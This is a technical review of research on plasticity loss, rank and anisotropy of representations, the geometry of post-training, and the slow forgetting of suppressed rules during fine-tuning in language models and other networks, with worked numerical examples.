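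The same study also trained a leaky ReLU network with a penalty, taken from Kumar and colleagues, that keeps the rank of the representation high. The network still lost plasticity, and its rank and error both rose between the fifth and tenth tasks. So a network can lose plasticity without losing rank, at least with this activation function and task.

Prakash and colleagues tried a similar penalty on four problems, including a walking robot whose floor changed. The rank penalty alone failed on all four, but it worked on all of them when combined with L2 regularisation. With both, the Hessian also kept many nonzero eigenvalues. L2 regularisation alone failed on the ImageNet tasks, so higher rank seems to help there if the weights also stay small.

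According to these results, low rank is a contributing cause in some networks but not a general explanation. Curvature fits more of the evidence, but the combined penalty changes curvature only through the size of the weights and the rank of the activations. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that their causal claim rests on experiments rather than proof. A more direct test would restore curvature while holding rank and weight size fixed.

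Low plasticity can be reversible. Joudaki and colleagues trained a network with ordinary gradient descent on 2.5 million examples of a changing regression task. Its rank fell and its error rose. When they switched to continual backpropagation for the next 2.5 million examples, both trends reversed. This shows that fresh units can restore learning, but it doesn't identify which of their effects is responsible.

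### Language models on a cycle of languages

Most of these experiments used small image networks. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained transformers with between 5 million and 314 million parameters, not counting the token embeddings. The models trained on 5 billion tokens of each of eight languages in turn, then repeated the cycle with fresh samples, up to 48 times. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight languages. They averaged the loss over this training, then discarded the copy.

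All the models eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese, though the changes were small. The 5M and 12M models began to get worse right after the first cycle, but the 83M model did so only after the seventh. Before that, training on other languages helped. The 314M model's average loss on Vietnamese fell by more than 1.5% before it began to rise.

The researchers fitted the start of the decline with

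T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters and T the number of 5-billion-token tasks. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of only 1.77. For a model with 1 billion parameters the formula gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and for 7 billion it gives about 9 trillion tokens. They compare this with work by Springer and colleagues (2025), who found that 1-billion-parameter models were harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, but saw no consistent effect in 7-billion-parameter models at 2 trillion.

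They conclude that scale delays the loss but does not prevent it. The delay is well supported within the range they tested, but the predictions for larger models extrapolate from a fit to eight model sizes, two of which lie some way off the line. T also marks the point where the harm from further training starts to outweigh the benefit of knowing more languages. Larger models gain more from other languages, so part of the delay could come from this benefit rather than from slower damage. In Joudaki and colleagues' regression task, by contrast, continual backpropagation's advantage over ordinary training grew with model size, which hints that scale could make the problem worse.

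The 5M, 12M and 27M models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt switches between languages were not necessary for the effect. The 27M model's average Vietnamese loss rose above its starting level after 475 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues counted dormant units in three of the models, defining them as units whose average activity is at most 1% of their layer's average. Dormant units became more common in the two larger models and were concentrated in one layer of each. They reached over 95% of the eighth layer in the 53M model and nearly 80% of the tenth layer in the 106M model. But in the 12M model, which lost the most plasticity, dormant units did not become more common from the fifth cycle onwards, even as the model continued to get worse.

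Dormancy is defined relative to a layer's average activity, so the count can rise because many units become less active or because a few become much more active. If 99 units in a layer have an activity of 1 and the last has an activity of 10,000, the average is about 101 and the 99 count as dormant, even if their activity has not changed. These models also use GeLU, a smooth activation function, so a dormant unit may still receive gradient. The figures show that activity became very uneven in some layers, but not that 95% of a layer had stopped working.

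The other measurements did not track the decline any better. The 106M model's weights shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles while its learning got worse, and the 53M model's weights grew during the first seven cycles while its learning improved. The 106M model's eleventh attention layer came to spread its attention almost evenly over the text, while the 12M model's first layer increasingly concentrated on a few tokens. The researchers describe all this evidence as correlational.

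They suggest that stronger weight decay or resetting inactive units could keep language models plastic, but they did not test either. Prakash and colleagues have no language-model results for their combined penalty. They expect that large models would use it only in selected layers, because finding the singular values takes a lot of computation.

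## Whether post-training narrows a language model's representations

A language model's post-training follows pretraining and typically includes instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Researchers have measured how widely a model's vectors spread at each stage, partly to see whether the later stages leave the model less able to learn. Their measures, and some of the disputes about them, come from earlier work on pretraining.

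### Why rare tokens end up close together

Many language models use the same vector, called an embedding, as a token's input to the first layer and as its row of output weights. In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) examined such embeddings in a transformer that translated English into German. Nearly every pair had a positive cosine similarity, so the embeddings lay in a narrow cone instead of spreading around the origin.

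The gradient of the loss explains this. In the notation of *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025), let h be the final vector for some context and pᵢ the probability that the model gives token i. One step of gradient descent changes that token's output embedding by

η(δᵢ − pᵢ)h

where η is the learning rate and δᵢ is 1 if token i is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. The correct token's embedding moves towards h and all the others move away from it. A rare token is almost never correct, so it almost always moves away, and so does every other rare token.

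Suppose the model sees only two contexts, with final vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the embeddings of two tokens that never occur start at (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1). Their cosine is −1. If each token's probability stays at 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.1, one pass over both contexts moves each embedding by (−0.002, 0). After 100 passes, the embeddings are at (−0.2, 0.1) and (−0.2, −0.1), and their cosine is 0.6.

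Gao and colleagues proved that the embedding of a token that never occurs grows without bound if some direction has a negative dot product with every final vector. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the final vectors (the smallest convex region that contains them) does not contain the origin. They argued that layer normalisation makes this likely. They also showed that, under assumptions about the curvature of the loss, the best embedding for a rare token is close to the one for a token that never occurs.

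In the example, training leaves the difference between the two embeddings unchanged at (0, 0.2). The cone therefore comes from a shared offset, and subtracting the mean restores the original cosine of −1. A shift common to the whole vocabulary would not affect the predictions, because it adds the same amount to every token's score and the softmax cancels it.

Gao and colleagues nevertheless considered the cone harmful and added a penalty on the average cosine between embeddings. This improved perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) by 2.0 points on WikiText-2 and translation scores by about one point. Zhang, Gao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* (2020), proved that this penalty is not enough to prevent the cone. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) delayed the training of rare tokens to measure their effect on the others,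 and attributed the degeneration of the whole vocabulary to them.

Fine-tuning doesn't always push embeddings into a cone. *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) found that it did so in some models but left BART's embeddings in their original shape. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) describes 2024 work that connects the cone to the softmax bottleneck, the limit on which predictions a model can express when its vectors have fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens. In small models, performance can drop at the same time as the cone appears.

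### A few activations that dominate the cosine

A word's embedding is the same in every text, but its vectors in later layers depend on context. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words in three early language models. If the vectors pointed equally in all directions, the average would be zero. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Researchers call this uneven spread of directions anisotropy.

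GPT-2's last layer was also the one in which a word's vector depended most on its context. In every layer of all three models, a single fixed vector per word could explain less than 5% of the variance in that word's vectors, after adjusting for anisotropy. In GPT-2, the vectors of words in the same sentence were no more alike than those of words from different sentences. Averaging by attention should make words in the same sentence more alike, so this suggests that most of the similarity came from something all the texts shared.

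*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) traces the problem to a few activations, called rogue dimensions, that dominate the cosine similarity. They respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, where attention sinks also tend to form. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between two tokens in first position was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere.

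Subtracting the mean does not always remove this effect. Suppose 767 of a layer's 768 activations vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, and the last is 50 or −50 with equal probability. The mean is already zero, but the effective rank is only about 8.

### Partial neural collapse in next-token prediction

Choosing the next token is a classification task with one class per token, so a language model might undergo neural collapse, though the conditions for it are poor. The classes far outnumber the dimensions, some tokens are much more common than others, the same context can precede different tokens, and training usually stops after a few passes through the data.

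In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories with 29,233 distinct tokens. Over half the sequences begin "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in about three quarters of those. Identical contexts produce identical vectors, so the vector for "Once upon a time" belongs to the class "comma" and to the class of every other token that can follow. If those classes collapsed completely, every vector in each class would equal the class mean. The classes would then share the same mean, and the model could never tell their tokens apart, which would ruin its predictions.

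Wu and Papyan found partial neural collapse in language models. They grouped vectors into classes by the token that came next. In larger and longer-trained models, vectors within a class varied less relative to the distances between classes, the class means were spread more evenly, and the output layer agreed more often with a rule that picks the nearest class mean. In full neural collapse, the output weights also line up with the class means, but in these models they did not.

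Part of the reported decline in variation could be due to longer vectors. Wu and Papyan took the measure V that Galanti and colleagues used for image classifiers and divided it again by the squared distance between the class means. Doubling the length of every vector leaves V the same but cuts the new measure to a quarter, and the class means did grow longer with width and training.

They also trained 21 copies of one small model that differed only in the order of the training data. The evenness of the class means and the agreement with the nearest-mean rule each accounted for about 49% of the variance in validation loss. The measure of within-class variation accounted for 19%, with a p-value of 0.0485, which would not be statistically significant after correcting for the seven properties they tested.

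### Expansion and contraction during pretraining

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed the spread of variance through whole training runs. They studied public checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. For up to 15,000 web texts, they took the last layer's vector for the final token and computed the covariance spectrum. They reported its effective rank and an exponent α, fitted so that the i-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to

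1/i^α.

A larger α means variance is more concentrated. With four eigenvalues, the effective rank is about 3.5 at α = 1 and 2.4 at α = 2.

The loss fell steadily, but the effective rank dropped sharply while the learning rate was still rising, then grew two- to threefold, then fell again more gradually. During the first drop, the models produced repetitive text. The same pattern appeared in other layers and with other test texts. Late in its training, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model seemed to begin another round of expansion and contraction.

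To connect these phases with what the models learned, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of a program that looks up the longest matching string in the training data. The match was usually about four tokens or fewer. Agreement with this program peaked near the end of the expansion. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly during the contraction, while accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, rose in both phases.

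SciQ accuracy was higher when effective rank was lower, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.89 across six language models. Garrido and colleagues found the opposite relation in self-supervised image models. Neither correlation shows that rank affects accuracy, and in the language models, rank and accuracy both also change with the amount of training.

When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance in Pythia-1B's representation vectors, the model's accuracy on SciQ fell from 83.8% to 22.5%, about what guessing among four options would give. When they removed those ten directions and kept the rest, accuracy was 84.9%. The information needed to answer the questions was therefore in the directions with less variance.

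Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a small linear model trained with cross-entropy. Directions with large singular values grow fastest, and training separates common classes before rare ones. Once the rare classes begin to separate, the model has too few dimensions to give each class its own, so it reuses the dominant directions and the effective rank falls. This contraction disappeared when all classes were equally common, when the model had nearly as many dimensions as classes, or when squared error replaced cross-entropy. The analysis assumes that learning one example does not affect the others, which is unrealistic for language.

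### Three kinds of post-training

For post-training, Li and colleagues measured checkpoints of Tülu 3.1, a public model with 8 billion parameters based on Llama 3.1. It went through three stages in a fixed order:

| Stage | What the model learns from | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | Rises |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Pairs of answers, one preferred | Rises |
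| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Its own answers, scored by an automatic check | Falls |

They suggest that supervised fine-tuning expands the representation space to store specific examples. To test a related idea, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 checkpoints from different points in pretraining on one set of conversations. Models tuned from later checkpoints had a lower loss on similar conversations, but their loss on a second dataset levelled off or rose slightly. Their win rate against models tuned on the second dataset fell from 14% to 9%. Later checkpoints also had higher rank, but longer pretraining changes much else, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

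DPO minimises

−ln σ(r₁ − r₂), with r = β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here σ is the logistic function, r₁ is the value for the preferred answer and r₂ the value for the rejected one. The ratio is the probability of answer y to prompt x under the current model divided by its probability under the starting model, and β is a constant. Li and colleagues point out that this is a contrastive loss with one negative example, and compare the rise in rank with similar findings in image models. The comparison has limits because DPO separates the probabilities of two answers rather than their vectors. Jing and colleagues showed that contrastive training can also cause dimensional collapse.

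The third stage is the most clearly linked to behaviour. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model was more likely than before to solve a mathematics competition problem at least once in 16 attempts, but less likely to do so in 256. Suppose one model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and another solves one of them half the time and the other never. With 16 attempts at each problem, the first model solves 15% of the problems on average and the second solves 50%. With 256 attempts, the first solves 92% and the second still solves 50%. Training can therefore improve typical answers while eliminating rare solutions.

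This is consistent with a narrower representation but does not show that lower rank caused the loss of solutions. The results come from one series of models, in which reinforcement learning always came last. Li and colleagues checked that the pretraining phases did not depend on the test texts, but did not check this for post-training. They describe their findings as mainly correlational.

Studies of weight updates don't settle whether post-training narrows a model's representations. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), keeping only the strongest direction of each update preserved 100% of performance on a mathematics test after reinforcement learning, about 62% after DPO and 2.5% after supervised fine-tuning. But in *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026), supervised training produced updates with a lower effective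 rank than reinforcement learning did in the agents' deeper layers.

The rank of an update is also a poor guide to the rank of the representation. Suppose a layer's outputs have variances of 4 and 1 in two directions, which gives an effective rank of 1.65. Doubling the outputs along one direction is a rank-one update. It raises the effective rank to 2 if that direction is the weaker one and lowers it to 1.25 if it is the stronger one.

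### Collapse defined by other tasks

*Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (2020) defines representational collapse in terms of usefulness rather than variance, as the degradation of a pretrained model's generalisable representations during fine-tuning. This is a form of overcompression, because the model loses information that other tasks need. The researchers fine-tune a model on one task, then train linear probes for other tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They use probes because the distance between old and new vectors cannot measure collapse, and mutual information is hard to estimate.

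Their remedy adds small random noise to the input embeddings during fine-tuning and penalises the resulting change in the output probabilities:

loss = task loss + λ × D(p(x), p(x + z))

where z is the noise, D measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This discourages fine-tuning from making the output depend sharply on small changes. It does not directly protect information for other tasks, because a network that kept only the current label could have almost no penalty. Whether other information survives is a question for the probes.

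*Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) instead penalises changes in the representation itself. Before fine-tuning, the researchers choose a class of functions that may relate the new vectors to the old ones. If the class contains only the identity, any change is penalised. If it includes rotations, the network can store the same information along different directions without penalty. The paper also notes that resetting the top layers sometimes improves fine-tuning, so preserving every layer may be a mistake.

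### Four tuning stages in a row

In a preprint on sequential post-training, Liu and colleagues examine whether repeated tuning makes later learning harder. In their main example, they put Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, through four rounds of supervised fine-tuning. After each round, they measured effective rank as a share of the available dimensions, then trained the model for a fixed budget on an unfamiliar task and used its score on that task as a test of plasticity.

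| Checkpoint | Score on trained task | Effective rank | Future-task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 54.2 | 0.74 | 71.0 |
| General instructions | 62.8 | 0.71 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics | 67.5 | 0.66 | 66.8 |
| Code | 66.9 | 0.63 | 64.9 |
| Safety | 70.1 | 0.58 | 60.7 |

The correlation between rank and future-task score is 0.99 over these five rows. But the number of completed stages correlates with the score almost as strongly (−0.985), so anything that accumulates during tuning could be responsible. A short extra round of tuning on general instructions raised the rank to 0.64 and the future-task score to 65.2. This is some evidence that the number of stages alone doesn't explain the score, though the general data could have improved rank and score independently of each other.

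This is weak evidence. The main tables give no uncertainty estimates, although the preprint describes three runs for its core experiments. According to the text, the trained-task score rose at every stage, but the table shows a dip after code. The starting rank is also surprisingly high for a language model, because a few activations can dominate the variance. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the rank at every stage here but raised it in Tülu.

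### How the test text changes the answer

Li and colleagues used the final token's vector in the last layer. Liu and colleagues used tokens from throughout 12,000 prompts and fixed answers, spread evenly over six subjects, and also examined earlier layers. The choice of tokens or layers could affect the result, and so could the mixture of subjects.

Suppose that within any one subject, a model's vectors vary along ten directions, each with variance 1. An eleventh direction separates mathematics, at +1, from general text, at −1. Fine-tuning moves them to +5 and −5 and changes nothing else.

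| Test texts | Effective rank before | Effective rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 10 | 10 |
| Nine tenths mathematics | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| Half mathematics | 11 | 3.5 |

The model's effective rank on the even mixture falls by two thirds, even though it has lost nothing and now separates the two subjects more clearly. Average cosine and CKA depend on the texts in a similar way. Subtracting the mean removes only what the chosen texts have in common, and a subject missing from them cannot affect the score. Using the model's own answers further complicates the comparison, because the tokens then differ between checkpoints.

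Liu and colleagues accept that a model tuned on mathematics should represent it differently, and propose comparing a fixed set of texts with texts from the subject the model was tuned on. Measuring rank within each subject would distinguish a loss of detail from a larger gap between subjects. Even a loss of detail can be useful specialisation. The loss is harmful if newly trained probes for other tasks become less accurate, or if the model needs more data to learn a new task than an earlier checkpoint did. Comparison with a model given the same amount of broad training would help separate the effect of specialised data from the effect of longer training.

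## Fine-tuning on restricted data changes behaviour first and representations later

It is hard to tell whether fine-tuning has erased knowledge from a pretrained language model or only kept it out of the output without a list of the model's features. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, avoided this problem by using an artificial language whose rules they knew. They trained small transformers on the language, deleted half of its rules and continued training on text that followed the other half. They then tracked how often a network used the deleted rules in its own text, and whether it could still interpret them in its input.

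### A grammar with synonyms

Every sentence in the language has 16 tokens and grows from one starting symbol. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with another pair, and the fourth round produces the tokens. A smaller tree with only two rounds could look like this:

```
        A
      /   \
     P     Q
    / \   / \
   a   c d   b
```

If P can become either "a c" or "b b", those pairs are synonyms, and swapping them turns "a c d b" into "b b d b" without changing anything higher in the tree. No pair belongs to two symbols, so every sentence has exactly one tree. To predict the second half of the sentence, a network needs to represent that the first half stands for P, but not which pair expressed it. After pretraining, synonyms therefore produce almost the same hidden vector.

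In the main experiment, each level had 24 symbols and each symbol had six equally likely rules. A full tree uses 15 rules, so the grammar allows 24 × 6¹⁵ sentences, or about 11 trillion. For fine-tuning, Luo and colleagues kept three of the six rules for every symbol, which left about 344 million sentences, or one in 32,768 of the original set. The fine-tuning text contained no new rules, and the loss had no special penalty for using the deleted rules. The networks had four layers and 12.6 million parameters. Pretraining took a million steps, and fine-tuning continued for up to 10 million.

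### What the network writes and what it can interpret

For the generation test, a network generated 8,192 sentences at each checkpoint. The researchers parsed each sentence and calculated the share of symbols that had been expanded with a deleted rule. Before fine-tuning, this share was one half.

For the similarity test, they took a sentence that used only kept rules and replaced one of its pairs with a deleted synonym. They compared the network's last hidden vectors for the two versions, at the position where it predicts the final token. After rescaling every activation to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, they computed

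q = average of (h·h′)/d

where h and h′ are the vectors for the two versions and d is the number of activations, here 512. If the deleted synonym still has the same representation as the kept one, q is close to 1. For comparison, they also replaced a symbol with a different symbol, which changes the sentence's structure. If q falls to the value for that replacement, the network separates a deleted rule from its old synonyms as much as it separates unrelated symbols.

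The share of deleted rules in the output soon fell from one half to nearly zero, but q stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps. In between, the networks could still interpret deleted rules but almost never produced them. Their loss on sentences with deleted rules in the context and kept rules at the end stayed near the theoretical minimum, then rose at about the time q fell.

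Prompting the networks with the first half of a sentence gave the same result. Even when that half contained deleted rules, most continuations used kept rules and fitted the symbol that the first half stood for. Much later in fine-tuning, many continuations no longer fitted that symbol, and nearly all of these followed first halves that contained deleted rules.

### Why some rules disappear sooner

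The networks stopped using deleted rules at the bottom of the tree first and those at the top last. Luo and colleagues explain the order by how much each deletion changes the next-token probabilities. Suppose six tokens can follow "a", each with probability 1/6. If a deletion rules out three of them, the other three rise to 1/3, so every probability changes by 1/6. With cross-entropy, the first gradient step moves the output scores in proportion to these changes. Deleting a rule higher in the tree changes the probabilities less, because the rule affects the next token through many combinations of lower rules, whose effects partly average out.

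With m rules per symbol, of which k remain, the typical change at level ℓ is proportional to

√(1/k^ℓ − 1/m^ℓ).

When k is much smaller than m, this is roughly 1/k^(ℓ/2). If the time to suppress a rule is inversely proportional to the change, each level should take √k times as long as the one below. For k = 3, the top level should take about 5.2 times as long as the bottom one. The measured curves lined up under this scaling, even though k was half of m and the full expression gives a ratio of only 3.8.

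The derivation also assumes that the network's features stay fixed and only a linear readout of them changes. To test this, Luo and colleagues trained a linearised copy of the network, whose output changes in proportion to changes in its weights. The copy began to suppress the bottom rules at the same time as the real network but was slower at the higher levels. The theory therefore accounts for the bottom level, and they say the rest remains an open problem.

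### Steady pushes and random steps

Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, makes every step in a weight roughly as large as the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. If the gradient keeps the same sign, the weight moves a distance of ηt in t steps. If the sign is random, most steps cancel. The squared distance then grows on average by η² per step, which gives a typical distance of √(η²t) = η√t. Moving a distance D therefore takes D/η steps with a steady gradient and (D/η)² steps with noise. For a distance of 0.01, this gives:

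| Learning rate | Steps with a steady gradient | Steps with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 333 | 111,000 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.0003 | 33 | 1,100 |

Tripling the learning rate makes a steady change happen in a third of the time and a noise-driven change in a ninth of the time. Luo and colleagues found both patterns when they fine-tuned networks at three learning rates, η. The output curves coincided when they multiplied time by η, and the q curves coincided when they multiplied it by η². Late in training, the distance between the current and pretrained weights grew approximately as √t and also followed the η² scaling of time.

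The noise comes from the random choice of training sentences in each batch. Once a network has adapted to the restricted grammar, the average gradient is close to zero, but the gradient for any batch of 128 sentences is not. If a random step damages the representation of a kept rule, the loss rises and later steps repair the damage. Deleted rules never appear in the training data, so damage to their representations can accumulate.

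Continued suppression could also explain the slow loss, because ordinary cross-entropy keeps pushing down the scores of tokens that are already very unlikely. To rule this out, the researchers dropped a token from the loss once its score was more than 8 below the highest one, which makes it at most 0.03% as likely as the top token. The use of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but q followed the same curve as before.

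They also changed how far the weights could drift. Weight decay moves each weight θ towards zero, and a similar rule moves it towards its pretrained value θ₀:

weight decay: θ ← θ − ηλθ

pull to pretrained weights: θ ← θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ)

Weight decay and the pull towards the pretrained weights each take about 1/(ηλ) steps to have a large effect, which is 100,000 steps for η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1. Neither affected the early suppression, which was over long before then. Weight decay made the representations fail sooner if 1/(ηλ) was shorter than the time noise alone would take to make them fail. The pull towards the pretrained weights delayed the failure and, when strong enough, prevented it for the whole run, while deleted rules stayed rare in the output. This is good evidence that distance from the pretrained weights matters, because the researchers changed that distance directly. It also shows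 that a network can suppress a rule while its weights stay close to their pretrained values.

### Drift that loses nothing

The term "representational drift" comes from neuroscience. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, recorded the same neurons in five mice for up to a month. The mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze, where wall colour showed them which way to turn, and their performance stayed mostly stable. On a given day, the activity of about 29% of active neurons indicated the trial type better than chance. Only about 2% of neurons did so on every day the researchers could identify them. The mice needed this brain area for the task, since inactivating it reduced correct turns from about 85% to just above chance.

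A fixed decoder of the whole neural population still predicted the trial type better than chance across days. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, a follow-up from the same line of work, describes a theoretical explanation in which activity changes mostly along directions that don't affect the decoder's output. However, *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* notes that decoders fitted on one day did worse on more distant days.

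Some of the measured drift may reflect changes in the animal's arousal or other behavioural states, not in how its brain encodes the task. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* (2022) examines the role of these states, which strongly affect neural activity. Artificial networks don't have this problem, because researchers can give two checkpoints exactly the same input.

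Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, showed mathematically how training noise can make representations drift without increasing the loss. Their network multiplies an input x by a matrix U to get a hidden vector, then by a matrix W to reproduce the input. The hidden vectors can rotate without changing the output if W rotates to match, so the best solutions, which all have the same loss, form a continuous surface in weight space. Each training example pushes the weights slightly off this surface, and later gradients pull them back. But nothing opposes movement along the surface, so the hidden vectors slowly rotate at random. The vectors of frequently presented inputs drift more slowly, as experiments on smell in mice had also found.

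This network uses plain gradient descent, so tripling the learning rate η would make the drift 27 times faster, rather than nine times. The gradient along the surface is proportional to the distance from it, and the average square of that distance is proportional to η. The squared movement per step is therefore proportional to η² × η = η³. Brains may follow neither rule. Micou and O’Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, found that drift measured in two areas of the cortex did not fit a Gaussian random walk, the standard model of many small, independent changes.

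In the linear network, the readout W turns with the hidden vectors, so the information stays usable. In Luo and colleagues' networks, training keeps the readout matched to the hidden vectors only for the rules that still appear in the data.

### Are the deleted rules gone?

A fall in q shows that a deleted rule no longer has the same representation as its old synonyms. The rule could still have a distinct representation that identifies the symbol. Luo and colleagues' linear probes failed to recover the symbol from deleted rules, but they had fitted the probes only to sentences with kept rules. A probe fitted to deleted rules might succeed. The rise in the network's loss shows that its later computations could not use any remaining information about the symbol.

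Their retraining test gives more direct evidence about what remains in the weights. They took checkpoints from throughout fine-tuning, resumed training on the full grammar and counted the steps until 45% of the symbols at a given level again used deleted rules. Networks restarted from between the two timescales relearned the rules at the upper three levels much faster than a new network learned them. Networks restarted from the last checkpoint relearned only the top level faster than a new network, and the other levels more slowly, so most of the benefit of pretraining had gone by then, at least in the single network they tested.

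Relearning began to slow while the probes still worked almost perfectly. Longer fine-tuning made the deleted rules less and less probable, and retraining had to undo this first. Slow relearning therefore does not by itself show that a representation has decayed.

When the researchers replaced one level's rules with new random ones instead of deleting rules, the loss first settled near the value for a model that uses only the structure below that level. The network then relearned the new grammar level by level. They measured representations in this experiment using the new grammar, so the results can't show how much of the old one survived. The experiments therefore establish the long delay before representational loss for narrower data, but not for data that contradicts what the network learned earlier.

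### Two languages and Python code

To test natural language, Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 34 million parameters on documents that switched at random between English and French from sentence to sentence. They then fine-tuned it on English alone for 100,000 steps. French nearly vanished from its output well before step 100.

To track how the model represented French, researchers shuffled all but the first and last words of a sentence and compared the shuffled sentence's final vector with the original's. The two vectors became much more similar after about 100 steps, which suggests that the model was losing the ability to encode a coherent French sentence. At about the same time, its predictions of English text after a French passage began to worsen. Later, a relevant French passage improved these predictions barely more than an unrelated one did.

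The two stages differed in how quickly French recovered when the model was retrained on both languages. After 100 steps of fine-tuning, it recovered almost at once. After 1,000 steps or more, recovery took nearly as long as teaching French to a model trained only on English, though less time than starting from random weights. Fine-tuning on French produced the same pattern for English. The pattern also appeared with English and Turkish, which share less structure, so it doesn't require closely similar languages.

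Output also changes before representations in this setting, but the results are weaker evidence that noise causes the later change. The researchers report fine-tuning at only one learning rate, so they don't test η against η². The gap is also much shorter than in the grammar experiment, and a steady gradient that takes longer to affect the representation could produce it. Weight decay is an unlikely explanation, because at their settings it would need about 167,000 steps to have a large effect, which is longer than the whole run, and models trained without it behaved similarly.

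The evidence from larger pretrained models is even weaker. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on Python files they had rewritten to follow a single formatting convention. One experiment used only four-space indentation, and another used only one method of inserting values into text. They report a similar separation of timescales only "in limited cases".

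If the account holds more widely, it would explain why a different prompt can sometimes bring back abilities that fine-tuning has suppressed. Luo and colleagues suggest that such models have been fine-tuned long enough to change their behaviour but not yet their representations. They also point out that stopping an unwanted behaviour through safety training does not by itself remove the representations behind it.

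### When a new output layer moves the features

Representations can also change early in fine-tuning, even without noise. When engineers adapt a pretrained network to a new task, they usually give it a new output layer with random weights. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) argues that training the whole network from this point can damage features that worked well before.

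A linear example shows how. Let the pretrained layer turn an input x into features Bx, let the new output layer compute v·Bx, and let e be the difference between this output and the target. With half the squared error as the loss, one gradient step changes B by −ηevxᵀ. The features of any other input x′ then change by

−ηe(x·x′)v.

Fine-tuning moves the features along v, the weights of the new output layer, even if those weights are random. The features move most at the start, when the error is large. Features also move for inputs that resemble the training data, but not for inputs at right angles to it. The output layer then fits the moved features, so it can do worse on unfamiliar inputs whose features did not move.

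The remedy is to train the output layer first with the features frozen, then fine-tune the whole network. By then e is small, so fine-tuning should change the features less. The paper reports that this improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data.

It also shows that the distortion occurs even at an infinitesimally small learning rate, which distinguishes it from noise-driven drift. If the learning rate η is reduced and the number of steps t is increased so that ηt stays the same, a steady gradient still moves the weights just as far, but the distance due to noise, η√t = √η × √(ηt), shrinks. Luo and colleagues' networks kept their pretrained output layer, which may partly explain why their representations changed so little at first.

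### Image features that outlast their output layer

Davari and colleagues used fresh probes to show that networks trained on image tasks in sequence also often keep old information in their features after their output layer stops reading it correctly. In *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) tested how much old data a network needs to preserve this information and its own accuracy on earlier tasks. They used replay, which stores a fraction of the pictures from earlier tasks and mixes them into later training. A small store protected most of the information that a fresh linear probe could read. Preserving the network's own accuracy took a much larger store, and the gap between the probe and the network disappeared only when they kept nearly all the old pictures.

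The table gives results from a variant with four tasks, 5% replay and a narrow layer that limited the features to ten dimensions. The figures are percentage points of accuracy lost on earlier tasks.

| What changes between tasks | Network's own output | Fresh linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| New classes, shared output layer | 52.3 | 26.2 |
| New pictures for the same labels | 46.4 | 35.1 |
| New classes, separate output layer for each task | 18.5 | 14.9 |

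The features also degraded considerably here, so they "stay" only in a relative sense. In networks that started from broad pretraining, however, newly trained probes performed almost as well as before, even with little replay.

Lanzillotta and colleagues attribute the gap to neural collapse among the few stored pictures, whose vectors leave most directions unused. Many different output layers can classify these pictures perfectly, but the layers disagree in the unused directions, where the other pictures from the old classes still vary. Training on the stored pictures alone can't determine which output layer is right.

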